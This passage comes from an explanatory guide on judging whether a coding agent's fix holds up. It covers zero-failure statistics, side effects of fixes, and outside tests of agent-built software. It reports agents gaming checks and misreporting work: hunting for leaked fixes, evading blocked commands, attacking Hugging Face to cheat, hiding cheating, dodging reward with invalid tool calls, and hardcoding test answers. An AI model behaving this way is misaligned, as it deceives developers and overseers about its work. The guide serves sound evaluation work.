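The drawback of this plan is that a single failure ends it. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows one failure would reject fewer good tools. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures or 77 with one. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the numbers are 299 and 473. The tool with the 0.1% rate would pass the 473-trial test about 92% of the time.

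The tester has to choose between these plans before starting. A tester who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 473 has given the tool two chances to pass. If the tool's true failure rate is exactly 1%, this raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. A tester who wants to decide along the way can use an "anytime-valid" bound, which stays correct no matter when the test stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one and finds that it needs only modestly more trials.

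Comparing the old and new versions requires a separate calculation. Suppose the old version fails in 5% of trials and the vendor has eliminated the failure in the new one. With 100 trials of each, the old version must fail at least six times for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. That happens only 38% of the time, so the test would probably miss a perfect fix. With 160 trials of each, the chance of detecting the fix rises to about 80%.

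For average scores, Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The variance ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from question to question. σA² and σB² measure how much each version's answers to the same question vary, and KA and KB are the numbers of runs per question. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. In Miller's main example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Since n is inversely proportional to δ², halving δ quadruples the number of questions needed. The formula relies on the same approximation as ordinary error bars, so it is unreliable when one version has almost no failures.

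### Repeated runs of the same task

Ten runs of one task are not ten independent tests. If the task can't trigger the failure, all ten runs will be clean, and the last nine add almost no evidence. If a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no failures, the 300 clean runs therefore don't support the 1% upper bound on the failure rate that 300 independent trials would.

How much evidence repeated runs of the same task add depends on the within-task correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At a correlation of 0, a repeated run adds as much evidence as a run of a new task, while at a correlation of 1 it adds none, because every run of a task gives the same result.

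*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of an average over n tasks with T runs each as the variance between tasks divided by n, plus the variance within tasks divided by nT. This equals the variance for nT independent trials multiplied by 1 + (T − 1) × correlation, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. For ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%.

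| Within-task correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.77 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correlations in the middle of the table are realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use. They didn't test coding agents, so a tester should measure the correlation on the tasks the tool will be judged on.

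The tester has to measure the correlation on a version that fails, because a clean set of runs has no variation to divide between and within tasks, which leaves the correlation undefined. The positive control can provide this measurement if the tester runs the old version on the same tasks with the same number of repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured work, and only after 32 or more for complex reasoning.

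Using the old version's correlation assumes that any remaining failures would follow the same pattern, but they might be more concentrated. A partial fix could eliminate the failure in 29 tasks and leave the thirtieth failing every time. The design effect is also only an approximation when there are no failures, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for related questions is unreliable in small samples. A cautious tester can count each task once, which gives the 9.5% in the last row.

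Tasks can also be related. Five close variants of one incident, or 30 tasks from one project, may all lack the same trigger. Miller describes reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the error bars up to three times as wide.

More tasks are therefore better than more repeats. A tester with a budget of 300 trials could support the 1% bound by running 300 unrelated tasks once each, but not by running 30 tasks ten times each. The tester still needs some repeats on the old version to measure the correlation.

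### Failures the detector misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. For a coding tool, thoroughness means the detector's recall, the share of real failures it catches. The tester divides the upper bound on the failure rate by the recall. If recall is 50%, 299 clean trials give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%.

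This correction applies in addition to the one for repeated runs. With both, the 300 clean runs in the example support an upper bound of about 11%.

Recall is itself an estimate. If a tester measures it at 80% from 30 planted failures, the true recall could be as low as 64%. After 299 clean trials, dividing the 1% bound on the failure rate by 80% gives 1.25%, and dividing it by 64% gives about 1.6%. The second figure is more cautious than a 95% bound needs to be, because it combines two worst cases. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that combining several such bounds makes the result increasingly pessimistic.

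The correction also assumes that the detector misses failures at random. If a script never recognises one form of the failure, its recall for that form is zero, and clean trials, however many are run, provide no evidence about whether that form still occurs.

### Results chosen because they were clean

A vendor that tests many models or tasks can report only the ones with no failures. Suppose a tool fails in 20% of trials on each of 100 tasks, and the vendor runs each task three times. About 51 tasks will have no failures by chance. If the vendor reports only those 51 tasks, with no failures in 153 trials, the formula gives an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, even though the true rate is 20%.

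The same thing can happen with models. If 88 models each failed in 20% of trials and each had three trials, about 45 would show no failures. This can't explain the whole of Curtail's list of 31 models, because many had around 30 trials.

A reader who knows how many models the vendor tested can correct for the selection. One simple method is to divide the permitted 5% error by that number. For 88 models, this changes the shortcut from 3/n to about 7.5/n, and the exact bound after 30 clean trials rises from 9.5% to 22%. The free software library *evalci* (2026) can compare many models and apply a correction automatically.

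Rerunning the clean models is better than correcting the old results because luck in the first trials doesn't affect the new ones. The ordinary bound then applies if the vendor reports every new result.

### From a rate to a number of incidents

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that turns written requirements into formal engineering models and corrects them until a checker finds no errors. All 604 cases ended without an error, which the paper reports as a failure rate below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence, for similar prompts in the same setup. A rate that low can still mean many failures over enough runs. Reporting an upper limit is a good way to state a clean result, but the cases came from four language models and may be worth fewer than 604 independent trials.

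If a coding tool failed in 0.5% of sessions, a company with 20,000 sessions a month would have 100 failures. A developer who ran one session a day would see the failure about once every 200 days and might well believe it was gone.

The figure of 100 is a worst case. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the failure rate after n clean trials. For 600 trials, this gives about 0.07%, or 13 failures a month. A team deciding whether it can tolerate the failure should look at both numbers.

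Earlier knowledge can improve the estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a dye for medical scans that harmed none of its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk of harm, twelve times the known risk of the older dye. Few doctors would have thought the new dye likely to be that dangerous. When Winkler and colleagues included a reasonable prior belief based on the older dye, the bound fell to 0.11%. But someone has to choose the prior, and a vendor could choose one that favours its product. A tester who uses this method should also report the rule-of-three bound.

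A worst-case rate can mislead when it is used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using the best estimate. A team that used an upper bound for its detector's false-alarm rate could likewise dismiss a real failure too easily.

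The tester also has to convert the failure rate per trial into a rate per session, because a trial may give the tool one opportunity to fail while a long session gives it many. If the tool fails at 0.5% of opportunities and a session contains ten independent ones, the chance of at least one failure in the session is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. The company would then have about 980 affected sessions a month instead of 100.

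To rule out an average of more than one affected session a month, the company would need an upper bound of 0.005% on the failure rate per session. That takes about 60,000 clean sessions, which is all of the company's use for three months. If one failure a month would be unacceptable, a mechanical block is a more practical safeguard than a longer test.

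## Checking whether the failure has changed form

A long run of clean trials can show only that the failure the tester counted has become rare. Even if a fix brings that count to zero, the same cause may produce a different symptom, the agent may avoid the failure by doing less, or the fix may break something that worked. A tester can detect all three problems by taking a few more measurements in the same trials.

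| What may happen | Example | What to measure beside the target failure |
|---|---|---|
| A new symptom of the same cause | The agent no longer claims tests it never ran, but runs one trivial test and reports success | Related failures, including unsuccessful attempts |
| Doing less | The agent stops guessing, but asks about every detail | Refusals, needless questions and unfinished tasks |
| Breaking something that worked | A ban on unrelated edits stops the agent from updating a file that the change affects | Success on tasks the old version could do, time and cost |

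The tester also needs these measurements for the old version, because a tool that refuses 5% of tasks has become worse only if the old version refused fewer.

### A new symptom of the same cause

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* describes a repository in which an agent removed a personal identifier from a file and then wrote the same identifier into the change-log entry about the removal. The leak scanner didn't check that log, and a test of the original file would have passed. Similarly, after the repository added checks for outdated documentation, other kinds of outdated statement appeared within days.

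The tester chooses which related failures to count by starting from the probable cause of the original one. An agent may report untested code as tested because it finishes without checking its work. If so, it might also delete a failing test or run a test that can't fail. Suppose the old version made a false report in 20 of 100 trials and did neither of these other things. If the new version makes no false reports but in 15 trials runs a test that can't fail, the vendor has eliminated the named failure, but the number of trials with unchecked work has fallen only from 20 to 15.

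#### Searching for an answer that isn't there

In Gui's November 2026 study, nearly every model searched for an answer that wasn't there. Gui built 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, removed the later fixes from each project's history and blocked the internet. Nine models attempted every task three times.

The models tried to look up the answer on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two were small jobs, such as correcting an email address in a copyright notice. The models usually began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. They looked first for later versions of the project, then in parts of the version-control system that developers rarely open, and finally across the rest of the computer. In one run, a model remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When every attempt to get the fix failed, it worked one out from the code.

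Closing one route can therefore lead to a more worrying search than the original one. Gui points out that on a developer's own machine, the widest searches could reach other projects and stored credentials. The study had no comparison group with the answer left in place, so it doesn't show how much closing the routes increased the searching. It also pools the three runs of each task, so it gives no failure rate per run. Gui suggests, plausibly, that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, but the study did not test this.

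Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was checking installed packages during a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem goes too far, because Jain's audit found that the same model, at its highest effort setting, retrieved known fixes in most of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs, though those runs used a different harness and the answers were accessible. Clean results on 20 tasks also only put an upper bound of 5% to 14% on the failure rate, depending on how much the repeated runs count. Gui did not test GPT or Qwen models.

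*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes similar escalation elsewhere. When Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get round the block. In the most extreme case, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

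A fix can also hide a failure without stopping it. In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising visible signs of cheating during training can teach a model to keep cheating but hide the signs. This is another reason to check records of the agent's actions as well as its own account of them.

#### Whether more capable models cheat more

In the comparisons that Rogero collected, cheating didn't always fall as models improved, so a tester can't assume that a vendor's newer model cheats less.

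| Comparison | Do more capable models cheat more? |
|---|---|
| Cursor's audit | Generally yes, except among GPT models |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Generally yes, except among Claude models |
| SpecBench, a test of long coding tasks | No, they cheat less |

The evaluation group METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same harness, although one model can't establish a trend. Results can differ between benchmarks because a better model can do more tasks honestly but can also find more shortcuts, and each benchmark offers a different mix of the two. A tester therefore has to measure the new model directly.

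The evidence is clearer that cheating has become more sophisticated. A detector based on how an old model cheated may therefore miss more of a new model's cheating, so the tester should measure the detector's recall again on the new model.

### Avoiding the failure by doing less

An agent can avoid making unrelated edits by writing no code at all. Cursor met a milder version of this problem while training its model Composer on live users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, 26 March 2026) explains the method. Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into a reward (a score that training tries to raise), and can release an updated version about every five hours.

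The model twice learned to avoid lower rewards without helping users. In one case, Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid tool call. The model began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never lowered its reward. Cursor fixed this by penalizing invalid calls.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the model's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was editing less often, and the company changed the reward to stop the decline. This is Cursor's own account, but a vendor has little reason to invent faults in its product.

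A tester who counted only bad edits would have recorded an improvement. So would one who counted questions, since Karpathy had complained that models asked too few. Cursor reports that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% in a live comparison. That drop alone could mean that the agent edited less and gave users less to complain about. But Cursor also reports a 2.28% rise in edits that stayed in the project, which makes the improvement more believable.

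To check whether a tool asks only necessary questions, the tester can write requests in pairs. One request leaves out a decision that only the user can make, and the other states it. A good tool asks about the first and carries out the second without asking. The second request is needed because a tool that always asks questions would otherwise pass. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, recommend small tests of this kind, which check a single action such as asking about an unclear request.

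Refusals distort failure counts in a similar way. Suppose the tester gives both versions the same 100 tasks.

| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 95 | 60 |
| Attempts with the failure | 10 | 4 |
| Failure rate per attempt | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Attempts without the failure | 85 | 56 |

The vendor could truthfully announce 60% fewer failures, but the failure rate per attempt fell by only about 37%, and the developer gets 29 fewer pieces of work that are free of the failure. Even the 37% may overstate the improvement if the new version declined the hardest tasks. The tester can check this by comparing failure rates on only the tasks that both versions attempted.

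### Breaking something that worked

A change to the harness can damage behaviour unrelated to the failure it was meant to fix. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites work by Borui Kang and colleagues, who call this harness-level forgetting and protect against it with a regression check on each update. A team can do this by keeping a set of tasks the tool already handles and running them before and after every change. If one of these tasks starts to fail, the team rejects or narrows the change.

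In an everyday example from the same repository, the owner added a timer that fetched new versions of files in the background, to stop agents from editing out-of-date copies. The timer kept running while agents were working, so it set aside and reapplied their uncommitted edits 197 times and sometimes caused file conflicts. The owner then added a lock that paused the timer during sessions.

The damage can be much larger when software tunes the harness automatically. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) had two such systems each tune a harness for one kind of task and then for another, without changing the model. One system raised the share of SWE-bench bugs fixed to 94.0%, but after five more rounds of tuning, this time for adding features, the share fell to 32.0%. When the second kind of task was writing tests, both harnesses lost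 nearly all their ability to fix bugs.

The researchers linked 87.1% of the newly failing cases to checks and requirements that suited only one kind of task. Others came from the order of work. One harness tuned for writing tests included an instruction to undo changes to the program before finishing, which makes a bug fix impossible. The 94.0% is probably too high, because the system was tuned and scored on the same 50 tasks, but that overlap can't explain a fall of 62 points.

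Even a harmless-looking addition needs a regression check. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave agents more tools, skills or specialist helper agents while keeping everything the earlier tasks required. Performance on those tasks dropped by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills and 46.4% with more helpers. Many of the tasks were office workflows, so the figures may differ for coding.

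#### Gains that hide losses

An agent's average score can rise while it gets worse at some tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, compared 16 automatically tuned agents with the originals and ran every task eight times. Each tuned agent solved some tasks that its original had never solved, but failed every run of some tasks that its original had solved. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it never solved ten of the tasks its original had solved.

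Some of this turnover is luck. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, it has about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in the first eight runs and never in the next eight. The tester can estimate the effect of luck by running the old version twice and counting how many tasks change result without any fix.

*AutoSaddler* (2026) measures both a fix rate, the share of failing cases that now pass, and a regression rate, the share of passing cases that now fail. In its tests, changes that steered the agent's behaviour fixed about as many cases as changes that added a capability, but broke considerably more, which may be because a broad rule applies to many tasks it wasn't written for.

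The better the tool already is, the less damage a fix can afford to do. *TransHarness* (2026) derives this condition for changes to a harness. If s is the share of tasks that already succeed, r the fix rate and b the regression rate, the change in overall success is:

(1 − s)r − sb

This is positive only if b is less than r(1 − s)/s. For a fix that recovers half of all failures, the limits on b are as follows.

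| Tasks that already succeed | Regression rate at which the fix stops helping |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |

A rule that helped a weak agent last year could therefore make a strong agent worse, even if the rule still fixes half the failures.

#### Time and cost

A fix can leave task success unchanged and still make the tool slower. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had Claude Code review its finished sessions and propose changes to its own instructions. In the SymPy project, it had tried to run tests with a program that wasn't installed. A two-line CLAUDE.md cut this mistake from five sessions out of five to none. The first line named the right program. The second told the agent to run the project's style checks before finishing, and the median session grew from 88 to 156 seconds. The checks may be worthwhile,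 but the tester could have learned that the fix didn't need them by testing each line separately.

Another fix, in the project Sphinx, listed tests that were already failing and told the agent to treat any other failure as its own fault. The list was incomplete. On a control task, one the fix was never meant to affect, four of five sessions compared their results with the unedited code, which none had done before the fix. The median time rose from 82 to 245 seconds. These effects could be seen only by running a control task.

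Small increases in token and tool use can add up over many releases. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code with the same model on 50 SWE-bench tasks. They found no statistically significant gain in tasks solved, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small gain. Every specific change that the researchers linked to a regression had passed the project's automated checks, which tested the harness's code and not the agent's behavior.

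Cost per attempt can also make a tool look more expensive than it is. In Wang and colleagues' study, eight of the 11 agents whose average success improved cost more per attempt. But one of those eight solved more tasks in four attempts than the original agent had in eight, at a lower total cost. The tester should therefore divide the total cost, including failed attempts, by the number of tasks completed.

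### Setting the largest acceptable loss

A tester who sees the side effects before setting a limit on them can excuse almost any of them. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), a system for revising harnesses, requires the agent proposing a change to record its acceptance conditions before the comparison starts. These include a list of protected tasks that must keep succeeding.

A team can base the limit on how much developer time the failure wastes. Suppose an agent makes unrelated edits in 10% of sessions and a developer needs 20 minutes to undo them. A perfect fix would then save an average of two minutes per session. If a developer loses 40 minutes to each failed task, a five-percentage-point fall in task success also wastes two minutes per session and cancels the benefit. A team that wants to keep at least half the benefit would set its limit at 2.5 points. It can also set limits for needless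 questions and waiting time, but the combined losses have to stay within the same two minutes.

The fix passes only if the results rule out a loss larger than the limit. Finding no significant difference is not enough. If the old version completes 16 of 20 tasks and the new one 14, the difference could easily be luck, but the results are also compatible with a loss of about 30 percentage points.

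The approximate number of trials needed for each version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the success rate of both versions if the fix does no harm, and δ is the largest acceptable drop in that rate. For a 5% risk of passing a fix that lowers the rate by δ, and an 80% chance of passing a harmless one, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. If the tool completes 80% of tasks, ruling out a ten-point drop takes about 200 trials of each version. Ruling out a five-point drop takes about 790, and a 2.5-point drop about 3,200. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces these numbers. A team that can run only 200 trials of each version should say that it has ruled out a ten-point drop but nothing smaller.

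*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard that reruns every earlier case and rejects the current set of rules if any case's score on any measure drops by a preset margin, even if other results improve. This suits failures such as exposing a password, which no gain in speed can make up for. The guard can't detect damage to work that the saved cases don't cover.

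Such a strict rule also needs repeated runs. If each of 100 cases has a 1% chance of falling by the margin through luck, the rule will reject a harmless change about 63% of the time. Mullen and Gunderman similarly advise judging a change on batches of runs.

### Fixes without measurable loss

Fixes often have side effects, but not always. Thaman's tighter test environments removed nearly 90% of shortcuts with almost no change in task completion. Treude and Baltes found that a list of three failing tests in the project Astropy stopped agents from rechecking those failures, which they had done in three of five sessions. Sessions became slightly shorter, and agents did no extra checking on an unrelated task. With five sessions in each group, though, Treude and Baltes could have missed a small loss.

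Checking each change before accepting it seems to help. *SAGE* (2026) replaced a simple acceptance rule with a statistical one. On the two benchmarks where the simple rule had let through the most regressions, the statistical rule let through none, and final scores rose from 34.15 to 48.78 and from 32.93 to 45.12. The statistical rule made little difference where regressions had been rare.

*GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that accepts a change only when its gains outweigh its regressions. If a new rule breaks an isolated task, the system adds a condition that limits when the rule applies. Across four changing streams of tasks, average performance never fell when the work changed, and on another benchmark the agent used 54.5% fewer tokens per task than without the system. The researchers were testing their own method, and its acceptance rule allows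 a loss on one task if the gains on others are larger. A team that can't accept a particular loss would have to protect that task separately.

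## Why a good demonstration may not hold over months of work

Most of the trials described so far last minutes or hours. A vendor's public demonstration may run for weeks and produce a huge program, but it still differs from a team's later work with the tool, when the team changes the same program month after month while other people depend on it.

| In a demonstration | In sustained work | Failures this can hide |
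|---|---|---|
| The vendor chooses the task | Requests arrive with gaps and contradictions | Guessing what an unclear request means |
| Failed attempts stay private | The team pays for every attempt | A low success rate, and false reports of success along the way |
| The project starts empty | The agent changes code that people already use | Unrelated edits, and new features that break old ones |
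| Nobody maintains the result | The team extends the code for months | Needless complexity, or a design that can't grow |
| An expert steers the agent | Whoever is available steers it | Mistakes that the expert caught or built tests to prevent |

Suppose a vendor films its agent building an online shop in an afternoon and announces that the agent no longer breaks existing features. The film is hardly evidence for the claim, because there were no existing features to break when the agent started.

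### A web browser written by agents

On 14 January 2026, Cursor published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account by Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, of agents that had worked for close to a week on building a web browser from scratch. Lin reported that hundreds of agents had worked on it at once with few conflicts and had written over a million lines of code. In a post that drew more than 6 million views, Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

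Two days later, the developer embedding-shapes tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). None of the last 100 commits embedding-shapes checked compiled cleanly, and the agents had merged recent changes while the project's automated checks were failing. Lin's post gave no instructions for running the browser and named no working version. The developer acknowledged that Cursor had never explicitly said the browser worked.

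Others had the browser running within about a week. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's, Willison found the pages legible and mostly correct, with some glitches. Lin then demonstrated the browser in an interview with Willison (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). It loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because an agent had switched off the unfinished engine for it.

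The demonstration could work even though builds had failed. Lin explains in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that Cursor had deliberately let agents commit code with errors. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin reports that with looser rules, the error rate stayed small and steady because agents soon fixed each other's mistakes.

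At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour, so 100 commits could have taken as little as six minutes. The search by embedding-shapes therefore can't show that the browser had never compiled. But Lin published no error counts, so outsiders can't confirm that the error rate was steady either. Lin acknowledges that a release would need a separate, cleaned-up copy of the code.

The week without human intervention was a single run. Between runs, people changed the instructions and the harness. The first version of the browser had a design that could not grow into a full browser, and vague instructions had led agents to implement obscure features. Agents had also used libraries for parts they were supposed to write, so for a later run people listed the libraries agents could not use. In earlier versions of the harness, agents had avoided difficult tasks or said they had finished when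 they had not.

Lin says Cursor built the browser to study how agents work together and never intended it for outside use. The project did show that a large group of agents could keep making progress for a week. The number of lines is much weaker evidence of what they achieved. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes later built a basic browser in three days with a single agent. That browser had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, though the two may not have had the same features.

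### A C compiler written by agents

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

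Carlini listed the compiler's limits in the same post. The new compiler relied on GCC, the long-established C compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The new compiler could not build every project, and the programs it did build ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off.

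Outsiders soon tried it on other code. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested it on Linux and on SQLite, a widely used database. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* used a program that simulates a simple computer. Regehr (2026) discussed results from Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs.

| Code compiled | Result |
|---|---|
| The "Hello world" example from the compiler's own instructions | Failed on newly installed Fedora and Ubuntu systems, because the compiler could not find standard files |
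| Linux 6.9 | All 2,844 C files compiled, but linking them into one program failed |
| SQLite | Correct answers, but a benchmark took 2 hours 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds using GCC without optimisation |
| Computer simulator | Correct output, 12% faster than with GCC without optimisation |
| Random programs | Incorrect translations of 14 of 101 from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen |

The failed Linux build doesn't refute Carlini's claim, because the outside tester appears to have used the compiler's own assembler for the C files, while Carlini's video used GCC's. Carlini had also warned that the compiler's own assembler and linker still had bugs. The failure does show that someone following a reasonable procedure could not reproduce the headline achievement.

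The SQLite figure makes the compiler look more than 700 times slower than GCC, but one database query accounted for about 98% of the running time. Without that query, the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. Results ranged from slightly faster than unoptimised GCC on the simulator to 158,000 times slower on the worst query, so a vendor or critic could have made the compiler look good or bad by reporting only one of them.

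The random programs exposed a more serious fault. The compiler can translate a program incorrectly without reporting an error, and the program then gives the wrong answer when it runs. Regehr considers the compiler more sophisticated than a student project but far below production compilers. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

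Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and spent most of the effort on the tests and feedback that guided them. For example, when all 16 agents got stuck on the same Linux bug, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files so each agent could look for faults in a different part of the rest. GCC was already a finished, trusted compiler, and few teams have an equivalent for the program they are trying to write.

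Near the end of the two weeks, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced automated checks to block such changes, but still listed the problem among the compiler's remaining limits. A demonstration that stopped after the first week might not have revealed it. Because Carlini disclosed this and the other limits, the compiler claim held up better under outside testing than the browser claim, which had left readers to infer how well the software worked.

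### Programs that pass only the tests the agent can see

Two demonstrations can't show how often large programs have hidden faults. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser for the data format JSON to an operating system kernel. The team's own solutions ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Held-out tests combined the same features as a user might. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping results separately, while a held-out test could require both in one query. The specification called for everything the held-out tests checked, and the team's own solution passed both sets.

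Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many programs failed the held-out ones. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the harness chose which version of the program to improve next.

The gap was larger on longer tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. At the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a tester can't predict a particular program's gap from its size.

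In the most extreme case, an agent wrote a "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept the fake one because it scored higher on the visible tests.

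Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking, but they found deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately without making the features work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The gap is good evidence of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

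The runs were also short for such large programs. Most finished within two to four hours, so an agent with several days might do better on the kernel. The results for Carlini's compiler, which agents spent two weeks writing, support this. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents on the same task in one of the benchmark's own set-ups was 55 points. Nearly all of the compiler's gap came from accepting invalid C programs, and the test suite Carlini had relied on contained only valid ones.

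#### More rounds of work on the same code

Giving an agent more rounds to improve its own program did not reliably close the gap between its visible and hidden test results. In several settings, Zhao and colleagues saw the gap widen as the agent added fixes for individual visible tests. In an earlier experiment, the same team followed agents through 100 rounds of speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible test timed each program by itself, while the hidden one measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks that improved only on the visible test rose from 26.4% after 10 rounds to 57.8% after 100.

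In these experiments, the goal stayed the same throughout. Real projects keep gaining new requirements, and an earlier shortcut can become an obstacle to meeting them. To test for this, a team can ask an agent to add ten features in sequence, each to the code from the previous round. After every round, the team reruns all the earlier tests and runs a few held-out tests that combine old and new features. Testing a single feature in a fresh copy of the project can't show whether earlier shortcuts cause problems later.

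Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When the visible tests for the database included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. A vendor that has improved its test suite therefore still needs held-out tests to show that its agent's programs have improved too.

### Changes that pass the tests but not review

A project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, might refuse a change even if it works. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, without telling them who had written each one. The changes covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

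Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test pass rate. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. Some had poor or inconsistent code, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't properly solve the problem.

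The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor usually can. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. However, maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that later models might do better.

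A vendor can truthfully report a higher pass rate even if maintainers still have just as much to repair. A tester who has access to a project's maintainers can ask them to review changes from both versions of the tool, mixed with some human changes, without telling them the source of each. Their reasons for rejecting changes matter as much as the rejection rate, since they may include the failure the vendor says it has fixed.

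### Projects that adopted Cursor

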